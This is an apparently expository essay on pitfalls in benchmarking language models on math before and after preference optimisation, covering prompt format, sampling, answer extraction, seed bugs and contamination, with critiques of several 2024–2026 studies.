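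Worked examples in the prompt show the model how to reach an answer and what a finished one looks like. If only one of the two models gets them, the other may solve the problems but still lose marks for format. In *Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?*, Munjal, Christophe and colleagues (2026) report a gap that may be partly due to format. They compared pre-trained models with their instruction-tuned versions on the GSM8K math problems. Without worked examples, the tuned Llama 3 70B scored 58.2% and the pre-trained version 90.8%. With eight examples, they scored 91.5% and 95.4%. The tuned Qwen3 14B rose from 67.0% to 97.4%, while its pre-trained version scored above 96% both times.

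Munjal and colleagues suggest that the tuned models rely on particular prompting patterns rather than on reasoning of their own. A more mundane explanation is that the tuned and pre-trained models didn't take the same test. The tuned models had to return their whole solution as JSON, a machine-readable format, which a program then parsed. The pre-trained models didn't have to use JSON, and a small helper model searched their text for answers.

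The sampling differed too. The score was pass@20, which counts a problem as solved if any of 20 attempts is right. The pre-trained models started each attempt from a different first token, so their attempts varied a lot. The tuned models sampled at a temperature of 0.05, which makes 20 attempts nearly identical, so pass@20 gave them little more than one real try. The researchers leave a comparison with identical sampling to future work. Until someone runs it, we can learn very little from the 33-point gap about how tuning affects reasoning.

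(There are other reasons for caution. In the same paper's results on medical calculations, the pre-trained SmolLM and Llama models have identical scores in six of seven categories, which looks like a copying error.)

The prompts for an SFT checkpoint and its tuned successor should contain the same examples in the same order. A second run without examples is also worthwhile, since most users don't supply them.

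### Temperature, length and stopping

Temperature controls how randomly a model chooses each token. If the two models run at different temperatures, one model's score often varies between repeats while the other's barely moves. At temperature 0 the model uses greedy decoding, so repeats should be identical, but in practice they differ slightly. Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing What Benchmark Scores Hide*, ran four models twice with greedy decoding and identical settings on 902 GSM8K questions, each in several wordings. Between 1.2% and 2.3% of the marks changed, about equally in both directions. The alternative is to sample both models at the same temperature and average several runs. Lee and colleagues averaged five test runs for each trained model.

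Using the same token limit for both models can still be unfair, because preference-optimised models tend to write longer answers and so have more of them cut off. Suppose the limit is 512 tokens, 3% of the SFT checkpoint's answers and 18% of the tuned model's reach it, and 70% of the cut-off answers would have ended correctly. The limit then lowers the SFT checkpoint's score by about 2 points and the tuned model's by almost 13. The difference of more than 10 points would look like a loss of math ability, though it comes only from the limit.

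When a token limit cuts answers off, many of them end mid-sentence at the same length. Evaluators should log the share of answers that reach the limit and raise the limit until that share is close to zero for both models. Reasoning models can need a very high limit. Epoch AI found that gpt-oss 120B, an open model from OpenAI, needs more than 32,000 tokens per answer on GPQA. Some answers will reach any limit because the model keeps repeating itself. If only the tuned model does this, evaluators should count it as a fault.

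The stop rule determines when the software ends an answer, normally at the token that ends the model's turn. If the software checks for the wrong token, even a model that ended its answer properly can run on into an invented question, as in the photosynthesis example, and the marking program may pick up the answer to that question instead. Stopping too early is just as bad. A rule that ends the answer at the first blank line will cut a solution off after its first paragraph, and the model that uses more blank lines will lose more marks.

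### Software, precision and servers

Two inference programs (the software that runs the model) can produce different text from the same weights. Tiny rounding differences change which token ranks first when two are nearly tied, and the answers diverge from there. Differences in precision, the number of bits that store each weight, have the same effect but can do more harm. A software mismatch usually raises some marks and lowers others. Running only one model at reduced precision is more likely to lower its marks slightly throughout, which is easy to mistake for harm done by the training. Faghih and colleagues left Llama 3.1 8B out of their rerun test because its first answers came from a different version of the inference software.

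Testing a model on someone else's server adds further risks. Epoch AI ran several open models on GPQA through different hosting companies and averaged four runs each. Some hosts refused requests because of rate limits, some returned empty or cut-off answers, and some imposed a lower token limit than they advertised. One host never received the setting for how long gpt-oss should reason, so the model performed the same at all three levels. Newer models fared worse than established ones.

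Epoch concludes that, of all the steps in accessing a model, the choice of host affects scores most. That conclusion partly reflects Epoch's decision to count any error that remained after three retries as a wrong answer, which it doesn't do for its public leaderboard. A developer who has just trained a model will usually run it on local machines anyway. To save time, the developer may be tempted to compare the model's score with a published score for the SFT checkpoint, but that score comes from someone else's software.

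Infrastructure errors should have their own column in the results. When Anthropic ran Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test in which a model completes tasks on a computer, as many as 6% of tasks failed because of these errors, most of which were unrelated to the model's ability.

A modern reasoning model's score on a simple multiple-choice test seems fairly robust to the details of the setup. Epoch also varied the prompt and temperature for gpt-oss on GPQA-Diamond, a 198-question version of the test, and got averages between 74% and 80%. With so few questions, one run at 77% has a standard error of about 3 points, and repeats under a single setting varied about as much. Epoch has separately found that most developers' own GPQA scores agree closely with its independent runs. But a 6-point range can hide a gain as small as the 1.9 points that DPO added to the Olmo 3 Think model's GPQA score.

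### Rewording the question

Each benchmark question has one fixed wording, but users phrase the same request in different ways. Faghih and colleagues measured how much wording matters on six benchmarks with more than twenty models. A language model rewrote each question, and judge models kept only the versions with the same meaning (human annotators agreed with 97–98% of the decisions they checked).

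In one part of the study, four models answered questions from three benchmarks at a temperature of 0.7. Each question had seven wordings, and each model answered each wording five times. In 11 of the 12 combinations of model and benchmark, two answers differed in correctness more often when the question was reworded than when it was repeated. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, Qwen3 8B's answers differed in correctness on 6.6% of repeats and 17.2% of rewordings. In the one exception, the model got only about 1% of the questions right, so its answers could rarely differ in correctness.

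On GSM8K, a typical model's result depended on the wording for about a fifth of the questions, so repeating a test many times with one prompt makes the results seem more reliable than they are.

Rankings are less of a concern, because average accuracy over all wordings put the models in almost the same order as accuracy on the original wording. In a before-and-after comparison, both models also get the same text, so some of the effect of wording cancels. An improvement limited to the benchmark's own phrasing does not cancel, and a tuned model could easily have one if its preference pairs contained similar phrasing.

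A small change in a score can also hide many changes on individual questions. When Faghih and colleagues switched on written reasoning in six Qwen3 models, average accuracy on MMLU fell by 3.0 points, but the models became more likely to answer correctly across different wordings on 25% of the questions and less likely on 32%. These figures somewhat overstate the effect of written reasoning, because rerunning the same model also changes some results. In the GSM8K rerun test, between 5.5% and 11.6% of questions moved up or down, and there is no such baseline for MMLU. None of the changes they tested was preference optimisation.

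Checking for this need not take more compute than a normal run. On five of the six benchmarks, asking half the questions in two wordings each estimated a model's average about as precisely as a normal run did. The sixth benchmark had only 106 questions.

### From text to mark

Once the answers are in, a program has to find the final answer in each text and decide whether it is right. For math problems, a sensible program works in this order:

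1. Look for a boxed answer. Many models learn to put the final result inside the typesetting command `\boxed{}`. If there are several boxes, take the last one, and count the braces, because a fraction inside the box has braces of its own.
2. If there is no box, look for a marked final line in the form the prompt asked for, such as "Answer: 28".
3. If there is no such line, take the last number in the text.
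4. Compare the result with the correct answer by value. Remove currency signs, thousands separators and units, turn both into mathematical expressions, and test whether their difference simplifies to zero. That way 0.5, 1/2 and 2/4 all match.

If the search finds nothing, the answer scores zero, but the program should log it as "no answer found" rather than as an ordinary mistake.

Strict match accepts an answer only in the prescribed format. Flexible extraction searches the text for an answer in any format, and its simplest version takes the last number. Suppose a model must write its final answer after "Answer:" when given the problem "Maria buys 3 boxes of 12 pens and gives away 8 pens. How many are left?" The correct answer is 28.

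| Output | Strict match | Flexible (last number) | All four steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| "3 × 12 = 36 and 36 − 8 = 28. Answer: 28" | correct | correct | correct |
| "She starts with 36 pens. After giving 8 away, she has 28 pens left." | wrong | correct | correct |
| "3 × 12 = 36 and 36 − 8 = 28. Answer: 28. To check, 28 + 8 = 36." | correct | wrong | correct |

All three solutions are correct. Strict match rejects the second because of its format, and the last-number search rejects the third because it takes the 36 from the check as the answer. A last-number search can also accept a wrong solution by chance. If the correct answer to a problem were 8, a wrong solution ending "after giving away 8" would pass.

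Now suppose the SFT checkpoint always writes in the first style and solves 72% of the problems. After preference optimisation, the model is friendlier. It solves the same problems but uses the second style a quarter of the time. Its strict score falls from 72% to 54%, and its flexible score stays at 72%. Someone with only the strict score would mistake this for a serious loss of math ability. The model has actually become worse at following the requested format, which matters if another program has to read its answers.

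The equality test can also go wrong. Munjal and colleagues marked answers to 500 problems from the MATH benchmark with two grading programs. One, Math Verify, failed to match two ways of typesetting the fraction 1/4. Both rejected a plain "C" where the answer key had "(C)" in a text command. The tuned Qwen3 14B scored 0.8 points below the pre-trained version with Math Verify, but 10.8 points below it with the other grader. On a harder set of altered problems, the tuned model scored 39.8% with one grader and 68.1% with the other, a larger difference than most training methods produce.

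### Marking that doesn't fit the prompt

*What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (Karmakar and Chatterjee, 2026) reports a mismatch between prompt and marking on ARC-Challenge, a multiple-choice science test. The scorer read only the first character of each reply. This worked when the prompt asked for a letter, and five small models averaged between 70.5% and 89.7%. When the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning, the replies began with words like "Let" or "The", and accuracy fell to between 9.8% and 19.8%, below the 25% expected from random guessing among the four options.

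A pattern search for phrases such as "the correct answer is" recovered 94% of the lost accuracy from the same text. It did worst on Qwen 2.5 7B, which sometimes repeated itself until it reached a 256-token limit. A second repair, which added "Final answer:" to the end of each reply and let the model write one letter, recovered slightly more than the whole loss. This is convincing evidence that the marking caused the loss, although the second repair gives the model a little help that a real user wouldn't.

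A prompt that demands JSON can cause the same kind of collapse. In *Format Sensitivity Index*, Mehta (2026) gave four models the same questions in five layouts. Phi-4 put its JSON inside a code fence (the marks that set off a block of code) in 85.3% of replies, although the prompt forbade this. The marking program could read only 2.8% of the replies, and accuracy was 0.7%. For Qwen 2.5 72B, the largest model, the choice of layout changed accuracy by only 2.4 points on average. Mehta's limit of 24 tokens per reply left almost no room for reasoning and may have made some of the failures worse. The models are also old now, but a marking program that can't read JSON inside a code fence would still fail today.

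The easiest protection is to keep every reply in full, so that anyone can mark it again. An evaluator can then use the same program for both models to report the strict score, the flexible score and the share of replies with no answer found. The first replies to read are those whose strict and flexible marks differ.

### Li's comparison of post-training methods

These problems are hard to spot in a finished results table, and one large recent study shows how much results can depend on them. *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (Li, 2026), a single-author preprint, reports about 240 training runs in a common framework, designed to compare methods that normally appear in separate papers with separate data and software. All models came from the Qwen 2.5 family and had 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. The preference pairs came from the models' own answers to GSM8K training problems, and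 the main test was GSM8K with greedy decoding.

Besides DPO, the study covers IPO, which replaces DPO's logistic loss with a squared one, and KTO, which learns from single answers labelled good or bad. It also covers SimPO, which drops the reference model and divides each answer's log-probability by its length. Li also ran supervised fine-tuning on the official solutions, and three kinds of reinforcement learning. Every run started from Qwen's finished Instruct checkpoint, which Li labels the "base model" in the tables. Supervised fine-tuning is therefore compared with DPO here rather than used as its starting point.

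Supervised fine-tuning and SimPO swapped places between model sizes on the strict scores. At 1.5 billion parameters, supervised fine-tuning was the best of the five methods that don't generate text during training, with 54.4%, and SimPO was the worst, with 38.7%. At 7 billion, SimPO came first with 85.8% and supervised fine-tuning last with 76.4%. One type of reinforcement learning scored 58.0% at the smaller size, higher than all five, but Li didn't run it on the larger models.

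The methods differed less on tests that the training didn't target. At 1.5 billion parameters, the best and worst methods were 19.3 points apart on GSM8K, 0.54 points apart on MATH, and 0.47 points apart on an average of three general tests. Li concludes that the choice of method matters mostly within the training distribution. But the general tests use the probabilities a model assigns to supplied answer options, so they largely wouldn't detect a change in how the model writes.

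In a second experiment, Li trained 20 variants of DPO at 1.5 billion parameters, five runs each, and found none significantly better than plain DPO. To account for chance findings across 19 comparisons, Li divided the usual significance threshold of 0.05 by 19. The best variant, ORPO, averaged 53.9% against DPO's 49.8%, but the difference did not meet this stricter threshold. SimPO, at 38.2%, was significantly worse. With only five runs per method, the experiment could have missed a real improvement over DPO.

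### How far format explains the reversal

Li publishes both strict and flexible scores for some of the runs. These scores come from the original runs, before a correction described below, so a few of the strict scores differ from those above.

| Method | 1.5B strict | 1.5B flexible | 3B strict | 3B flexible | 7B strict | 7B flexible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting checkpoint | 31.16 | – | 10.69 | 62.93 | 75.82 | – |
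| Supervised fine-tuning | 54.66 | 55.57 | 18.04 | 44.28 | 76.42 | 80.29 |
| DPO | 51.18 | 49.81 | 16.45 | 42.91 | 83.85 | 84.99 |
| IPO | 52.39 | 52.31 | – | – | 81.35 | 83.09 |
| KTO | 51.71 | 51.18 | – | – | 80.21 | 82.49 |
| SimPO | 43.44 | 43.06 | 6.90 | 40.56 | 85.82 | 80.97 |

The 3-billion model is the most striking case. Before any training it scored 62.93% under flexible extraction and 10.69% under strict match, so it evidently solved most of the problems but wrote few of the answers in the required form. DPO then raised its strict score by almost 6 points and lowered its flexible score by 20 points. An evaluator could therefore report either an improvement or severe damage from the same replies, depending on which score they used. The drop in the flexible score suggests real harm but doesn't prove it, because flexible extraction looks for the last number in a reply and would miss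 correct solutions if the trained models went on writing after their answers.

Li used no worked examples for the 0.5-billion-parameter model and eight for the 1.5- and 7-billion models, but doesn't state the number for the 3-billion model. If that model was given none, it may not have learned what form of answer the marking program accepts.

This also undermines Li's estimate that model size adds about 50 points, far more than any choice of method. The untrained checkpoint's strict score rises from 10.69% at 3 billion parameters to 75.82% at 7 billion, but the smaller model already scored 62.93% under flexible extraction. Much of the apparent effect of size between these two models is therefore due to format.

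Format explains part of SimPO's rise between the two model sizes and hardly any of DPO's. Under strict match, SimPO goes from 11.2 points behind supervised fine-tuning at 1.5 billion parameters to 9.4 ahead at 7 billion. Under flexible extraction, it goes from 12.5 behind to 0.7 ahead, and finishes fourth of five instead of first. DPO gains more than 10 points on supervised fine-tuning under either marking method, going from 3.5 behind to 7.4 ahead under strict match and from 5.8 behind to 4.7 ahead under flexible extraction. The claim that "the worst method becomes the best" therefore holds only under strict match, but DPO trails supervised fine-tuning in the small model and leads it in the large one under both methods.

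Another oddity is that SimPO's 7-billion model scores almost 5 points higher on strict match than on flexible extraction. Li attributes this to exceptionally good formatting, but good formatting alone should make the two scores equal. Strict match can find right answers that flexible extraction misses only if something makes flexible extraction return the wrong answer. The obvious candidate is text after the marked answer, as in the third output about Maria's pens. If so, the supposedly best-formatted model often fails to stop after answering. Li has released the raw outputs, so anyone can check.

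Li tests whether a change in training technique caused the reversal, since the 7-billion-parameter runs used LoRA, which trains only added weights, while the smaller models were trained in full. At 3 billion parameters, the two techniques gave similar scores. But those were strict scores from a model that nearly always failed on format, so they could hardly have revealed a difference in math ability.

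### Identical runs and reported spreads

Repeated training runs are supposed to use different random seeds, which set the order of the training data, among other things. Li discovered afterwards that the repeats had all shuffled the data identically, because the framework never passed the seed to the PyTorch component that does the shuffling, and this component defaults to a seed of 0. Every repeat of a method such as DPO therefore performed exactly the same updates. At 1.5 billion parameters, all three DPO runs scored exactly 51.18%. Li deserves credit for reporting the bug, because it makes results look stable and other groups may well have it too.

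After a fix, new runs at 1.5 billion parameters ranked the five methods in the same order as before. DPO's three runs now scored between 48.2% and 49.6%, all below the old figure, and SimPO's average fell from 43.4% to 38.7%. Li also reran the methods at 3 billion parameters, where two DPO runs differed by 4 points. The paper gives no corrected runs at 7 billion. Its table lists a spread of "±0.0" at that size for supervised fine-tuning, DPO and SimPO, almost certainly because one run was counted twice. The reversal at 7 billion therefore rests on a single distinct run per method. SimPO's 2-point lead over DPO could easily be luck, but the 7-point gap between DPO and supervised fine-tuning is harder to attribute to luck.

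The experiment with 20 variants has an unresolved problem. According to Li, 12 of the variants reached byte-identical final losses in all five runs, which is what the bug would produce. Identical models should get nearly identical scores under greedy decoding. Yet every variant has a reported spread, with a standard deviation of at least 1.4 points for 18 of the 20. Differences between test runs are too small to explain this. If 2% of the marks changed at random, as in the reruns by Faghih and colleagues, about 26 of GSM8K's 1,319 test problems would flip, and the flips would mostly cancel, leaving a typical difference of about 0.4 points. Either the runs weren't identical or something else caused the spread.

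Whether a variant counts as better than DPO depends on how much scores vary between runs. DPO's standard deviation was 2.27 points in the sweep but only 0.61 in the corrected runs at the same size. With the smaller standard deviation, ORPO's 4-point lead would have been clearly significant. In the corrected runs, all three IPO models scored higher than all three DPO models. It may still be true in general that no variant beats plain DPO, and the fact that most of the 20 variants scored within a few points of each other is some evidence for this. But until someone repeats the experiment with working seeds, the result is much less certain than 100 training runs would suggest.

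## Math problems as a test of lost or gained accuracy

Most published results on math use GSM8K, MATH or AIME. These differ so much in difficulty that the same model can score near the maximum on one and near zero on another.

### GSM8K, MATH and AIME

GSM8K contains about 8,500 grade-school word problems, with 1,319 in the test set. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues introduced it in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021). Each problem takes two to eight steps of basic arithmetic. In one, Natalia sells clips to 48 friends in April and half as many clips in May, and the model has to find the total, 72.

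MATH, from *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2021), has 12,500 problems from high-school competitions, 5,000 of them for testing. The problems cover seven subjects, including algebra, number theory and geometry, at five levels of difficulty. An answer can be a fraction, an interval or a pair of coordinates. One problem asks for the polar coordinates of the point (0, 3), which are (3, π/2).

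Many evaluators use only MATH-500, a random sample of 500 MATH test problems that Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues set aside for *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023). The researchers moved the other 4,500 test problems into their training data, so the full MATH test is not a fair test of a model trained on that data.

AIME has two 15-problem papers each year, and every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. The first problem of 2025 asks for the sum of all number bases above 9 in which "17" divides "97". In base $b$ these numbers are $b+7$ and $9b+7$. Since $9b+7 = 9(b+7) - 56$, the first divides the second only if it also divides 56. That leaves $b = 21$ and $b = 49$, which add up to 70. Later problems on the same paper are much harder.

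For small models, even the first two sets can be difficult. In *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues, 2026), seven models with 1 to 8 billion parameters scored between 45% and 61% on GSM8K and between 7% and 23% on MATH-500 before preference optimisation. Model family also matters. *Hard Negative Sample–Augmented DPO Post-Training for Small Language Models* (Lu, Zhu and Yu, 2026) started from Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct, a specialised math model with only 1.5 billion parameters that already scored 83.4% on GSM8K and 76.2% on MATH.

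At the high end, the Olmo 3 Think model scored 95.6% on MATH before its preference stage. AIME stayed difficult for a little longer. In their survey of mathematical reasoning, Wang and colleagues note that Grok 3 Beta, an early-2025 model, scored 83.9% on AIME 2024, which they cite as a sign of rapid progress. In August 2025, OpenAI reported that GPT-5 scored 94.6% on AIME 2025 without tools, which leaves fewer than two of the 30 problems unsolved.

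A saturated test can still reveal a loss of accuracy. A model at 96% has almost no room to improve, but it can lose 10 points as easily as any other model. A test on which the model scores close to zero can show gains but hardly any loss.

### One attempt, many attempts and majority vote

The simplest score is the share of problems that a model solves in a single attempt. On a small test, this score depends heavily on luck when the model samples its answers. If a model has an even chance of solving each of 30 AIME problems, each worth 3.3 points, its score varies by about 9 points (one standard deviation) from run to run.

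Evaluators can reduce this variation by letting the model attempt every problem $k$ times. If $c_i$ of the attempts at problem $i$ are correct and there are $N$ problems, the averaged score is

$$
\text{avg@}k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{c_i}{k}
$$

With 16 attempts, the 9 points shrink to a little over 2. In *Decomposing the Delta*, Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used 16 attempts for AIME and a similar contest because the sets are small and results vary a lot from one attempt to the next. They used one attempt for their larger benchmarks.

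A majority vote also uses several attempts at each problem, but it scores only the most common final answer. Wang and colleagues describe this method, known as self-consistency, as a way to make answers more reliable. A majority-vote score therefore measures the model together with a procedure that most users never run.

The following invented example shows what a reader can miss by relying on a single score. The table gives the chance of a correct answer on each attempt at four problems. Wrong answers to the first three are scattered, but on the fourth the model gives the same wrong answer 70% of the time.

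| | Problem 1 | Problem 2 | Problem 3 | Problem 4 | Expected average | Likely majority-vote score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT checkpoint | 60% | 60% | 60% | 20% | 50% | 75% |
| Tuned model A | 90% | 90% | 90% | 20% | 72.5% | 75% |
| Tuned model B | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 50% | 50% |

Model A is much more reliable than the SFT checkpoint, but the majority vote doesn't reflect this because the correct answer was already the most common one on the first three problems. Model B has the same average as the SFT checkpoint, although it can no longer solve the third problem. With a single attempt at each problem, any of these models could score 50%. The averaged score is usually the best one to report, along with the number of correct attempts for each problem, which would show model B's failure on the third.

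### What a pair can teach about correctness

Preference pairs may contain no information about correctness. For example, raters may prefer one of two correct solutions because it has a friendlier tone or clearer headings. Training on that pair teaches the model to write in the preferred style, and any change in its arithmetic is a side effect.

Pairing a correct solution with an incorrect one gives a more direct signal. Lu and colleagues illustrate this with a problem in which John buys four notebooks at \$3 each, gets 10% off and pays with a \$20 bill. The chosen solution calculates the discounted total, \$10.80, and subtracts it from \$20 to get \$9.20. The rejected solution also calculates \$10.80, by working out the discount per notebook, but then subtracts the full price of \$12 and gets \$8.00.

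How much of the training signal reaches the mistake depends on where the two texts diverge. The gain of an answer in DPO is a sum over its tokens, so the difference between the two gains is

$$
g(y_w)-g(y_l)=\sum_{t}\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_{w,t}\mid x,y_{w,<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{w,t}\mid x,y_{w,<t})}-\sum_{t}\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_{l,t}\mid x,y_{l,<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{l,t}\mid x,y_{l,<t})}
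$$

where $y_{w,t}$ is token $t$ of the chosen answer and $y_{w,<t}$ is everything before it. If the two answers begin with the same tokens, those terms are identical and cancel out. A pair that differs only in its last line would put the entire signal on that line. John's two solutions already diverge in their second step, so DPO also pushes down several correct steps in the rejected one.

*Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization* (Pang, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) was an early success in training on pairs of correct and incorrect solutions. The model wrote many solutions to each training problem, and the researchers paired them, trained on the pairs and repeated the process with the new model. Llama-2-70B-Chat rose from 55.6% to 81.6% on GSM8K, and to 88.7% with a majority vote over 32 attempts. On MATH it rose from 12.5% to 20.8%. The loss included a supervised term on the correct solutions,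 which accounted for much of the gain. The first round reached 73.1% on GSM8K with this term, while DPO without it reached 61.8%. The starting model was weak by today's standards, so it is no longer reasonable to expect gains this large.

### When correctness labels matter less than expected

Later experiments complicate the idea that the label "correct" is what improves accuracy. Lu and colleagues trained three 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 models on randomly drawn pairs, always preferring the correct solution to the incorrect one. They repeated this with pairs that a checking program selected and weighted, looking for rejected solutions that were close to correct but contained a clear flaw. Scores come from greedy decoding and are averaged over five training runs for random pairs and three for selected pairs.

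| Starting model | MATH: before | MATH: random pairs | MATH: selected pairs | GSM8K: before | GSM8K: random pairs | GSM8K: selected pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 55.3 | 54.5 | 57.2 | 71.9 | 72.6 | 74.2 |
| The same after SFT on math | 65.2 | 64.1 | 67.1 | 76.3 | 77.1 | 80.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct | 76.2 | 75.3 | 77.7 | 83.4 | 84.0 | 86.2 |

Random pairs raised GSM8K by 0.6 to 0.8 points and lowered MATH by 0.8 to 1.1. These changes are small but consistent in direction across all three models, so testing only GSM8K would probably have missed a slight loss on harder problems. One sentence in the paper gives a small MATH gain for the first model, but the paper's table shows a loss.

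Lu and colleagues suggest that final-answer labels are too noisy for MATH, because an incorrect solution may consist of sound steps and one slip. This explanation is hard to reconcile with their notebook example, which they present as a model of a useful pair even though the rejected solution has sound steps and one slip. The experiment also changed the selection of pairs and their weights together, so it can't show which change produced the gains.

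Lee and colleagues tested the effect of the preference labels more directly. They used 3,500 problems and solutions from a 4-billion-parameter Nemotron model to train the 8-billion-parameter version with DPO. They compared four training sets, with preferences for correct over incorrect solutions, one correct solution over another, one incorrect solution over another, and incorrect over correct solutions. The starting model averaged about 71.1% on math. Training on any of the four sets, including the one with reversed labels, raised the average to between 71.9% and 73.0%. Preferring correct over incorrect solutions gave the highest average, which fits the usual view.

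They conclude that much of the signal lies in the quality of the reasoning rather than in the final answer. The gain from reversed labels is hard to reconcile with this. Incorrect solutions are presumably less coherent on average, so preferring them should have taught the model worse reasoning. A gain with both normal and reversed labels more likely comes from something that reversing them doesn't affect, such as training on solutions from a related model, or from variation between runs. Correctness labels could explain at most the 1.1-point difference between the best and worst sets here.

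Other results in the paper support the quality argument better. A judge model rated each solution on five qualities, such as whether each step follows from the one before. On hard math problems, training on the 5,000 pairs with the largest differences in quality gave results within 0.65 points of training on all 16,500.

Lee and colleagues also paired answers from progressively stronger models with answers from the same weak one. As the gap between the paired models widened, math scores barely changed, while science and code scores rose. They suspect that the model they were training was already too good at math to gain much more. A flat math score after preference optimisation may therefore mean only that the model had little room to improve on the test.

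### A shortcut in the formatting

Pairs can also teach formatting in place of math. When all chosen answers come from a large model and all rejected ones from a small one, as in Olmo 3, any habit in which the two models differ predicts the label, as Curci and colleagues point out. Suppose the large model puts its answer in a box with probability $p_c$ and the small one with probability $p_r$. Someone who guesses that the boxed answer is the chosen one, and tosses a coin when both or neither have a box, is right with probability

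$$
p_c(1-p_r)+\tfrac12\bigl[p_cp_r+(1-p_c)(1-p_r)\bigr]=\tfrac12+\tfrac12(p_c-p_r)
$$

With hypothetical rates of 90% and 20%, the guess is right 85% of the time without anyone checking the arithmetic. DPO can use the same shortcut to lower its loss.

To see how strong such stylistic habits are, Curci and colleagues recorded 11 style features of GSM8K answers, including boxes, bold text and bullet points, but not length. They trained a simple classifier on these features to tell chosen answers from rejected ones. For one pair of models, it ranked a random chosen answer above a random rejected one 83% of the time. For a second pair, which they picked to show how extreme the problem can get, it did so every time.

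They then trained OLMo2-1B-SFT on the same prompts with different answers. Pairs from many models, ranked by a judge, raised GSM8K accuracy by 6.29 points from 51.86% and MATH-500 accuracy by 0.60 points from 14.60%. Pairs from just two models raised GSM8K by 0.50 points and lowered MATH-500 by 1.12 points, on average over five combinations.

The advantage of judge-ranked data is less clear in the other models. On MATH-500, two-model pairs did slightly better than judge-ranked data for three of the four models tested with the same five combinations. Mistral-7B, for example, gained 1.88 points from two-model pairs and 0.40 from judge-ranked data. Judge-ranked data has a large overall advantage mostly because of instruction following. Using nine models instead of two, still without a judge, raised GSM8K results for two models and lowered them for the other two, compared with the average two-model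 pair. The shortcut clearly exists, but these experiments don't show that it generally harms math.

### Math scores after training on general preferences

Most preference data covers ordinary requests rather than math, so the effect on math depends on the model and the method. Qu, Han and colleagues (2026) show this in *LSC-DPO*. They fine-tuned Llama3-8B and Qwen3-8B on chat data with supervised learning, then trained them on UltraFeedback with DPO and ten other methods. Their method, LSC-DPO, adjusts β during training so that the loss keeps responding to the pairs. R-DPO adds a penalty that discourages the model from learning to prefer long answers, and ORPO combines supervised fine-tuning and preference learning in one loss. The table gives GSM8K scores for some of the methods.

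| Method | Llama3-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 49.20 | 82.18 |
| DPO | 54.97 | 84.46 |
| LSC-DPO | 53.98 | 84.53 |
| KTO | 53.37 | 84.99 |
| SimPO | 52.54 | 84.84 |
| ORPO | 44.35 | 67.48 |
| R-DPO | 39.58 | 84.23 |

DPO improved both models' math scores, although the preference pairs were not built for math. R-DPO left Llama almost 10 points below the SFT checkpoint and more than 15 below DPO. However, R-DPO raised Qwen's score by 2 points, and the Llama model also scored below its SFT checkpoint on TruthfulQA, which needs no worked solution. The Llama run may therefore have had a more general problem than the length penalty cutting out working steps. ORPO was the worst method for Qwen, lowering its score by nearly 15 points.

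Conversation tests did not reveal the drop in math accuracy after R-DPO training. On AlpacaEval 2, where a judge compares answers to everyday requests, the Llama model trained with R-DPO did about as well as the one trained with DPO (19.5% against 19.2%, after a correction for length). Qu and colleagues use GSM8K to check that models keep their abilities, and this case shows why that check is needed.

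General preference data can do more harm when the starting model is already strong. In *Preference Data Selection for Mitigating the Alignment Tax in Large Language Models*, Kim, Lian and colleagues (2026) studied the alignment tax, the loss of other abilities that can come with preference optimisation. They used DPO to train two finished chat models on human ratings of helpfulness or harmlessness. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fell from 84.91% on GSM8K to 76.27% with the helpfulness pairs and 76.57% with the harmlessness pairs. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct changed little with the helpfulness pairs (84.08% to 83.85%) but fell to 80.74% with the harmlessness pairs.

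Kim and colleagues' Llama model lost over 8 points on math problems, while Qu and colleagues' Llama model gained nearly 6 with DPO. The first started at 85% and the second at 49%, so the first had far more accuracy to lose. Kim and colleagues also trained for three passes over the data at a fairly high learning rate, which probably changed the model a lot.

Some preference pairs lower test scores more than others. Kim and colleagues sorted the pairs by the difference in average log-probability per token that the starting model gave the two answers, then trained a separate Llama model on each fifth of the data. The average score over five ability tests fell by 0.08 points for the fifth with the smallest differences and by 3.48 points for the fifth with the largest. They then combined this measure with two others to select 5% of the pairs. Llama scored 85.60% on GSM8K after training on the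 selected helpfulness pairs and 83.17% after training on a random 5%. Most of the protection against lost accuracy therefore came from using less data, and selection added about 2.4 points.

### Whether the score still measures ability

GSM8K and MATH have been public since 2021, so their problems and solutions have had years to spread into training data. Contamination (the presence of test questions or close copies in that data) raises a score without improving the model's math.

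Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) tested for contamination in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*. People wrote more than 1,000 new problems, called GSM1k, to match GSM8K in difficulty. Some models scored up to 8 points lower on the new problems. Models that assigned a higher probability to the text of GSM8K problems tended to lose more, which suggests memorisation. However, the strongest models showed little or no drop, and every model could solve many problems it had never seen, so contamination didn't account for most of any model's ability.

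*GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates and filled them with new names and numbers. Most models did somewhat worse on the new versions, and their scores varied from one set of numbers to the next. The researchers also tested problems with irrelevant details added. In one, someone picks kiwis over three days, five of them a bit smaller than average, and several models subtracted those five from the total. Some models lost as much as 65% of their accuracy on such problems. The researchers took this as evidence that models match patterns instead of reasoning.

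Ivanova and colleagues replied in *Towards More Rigorous Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) that chance explains much of the variation between versions. If a model solves 80% of problems, its score will vary by about 4 points between sets of 100, even if the choice of numbers makes no difference. They also noted that the templates tend to produce larger numbers, so the arithmetic may be harder. The effect of adding irrelevant details is better evidence of a real weakness, though the models tested are now at least two generations old. The templates are still useful to evaluators as a supply of new problems.

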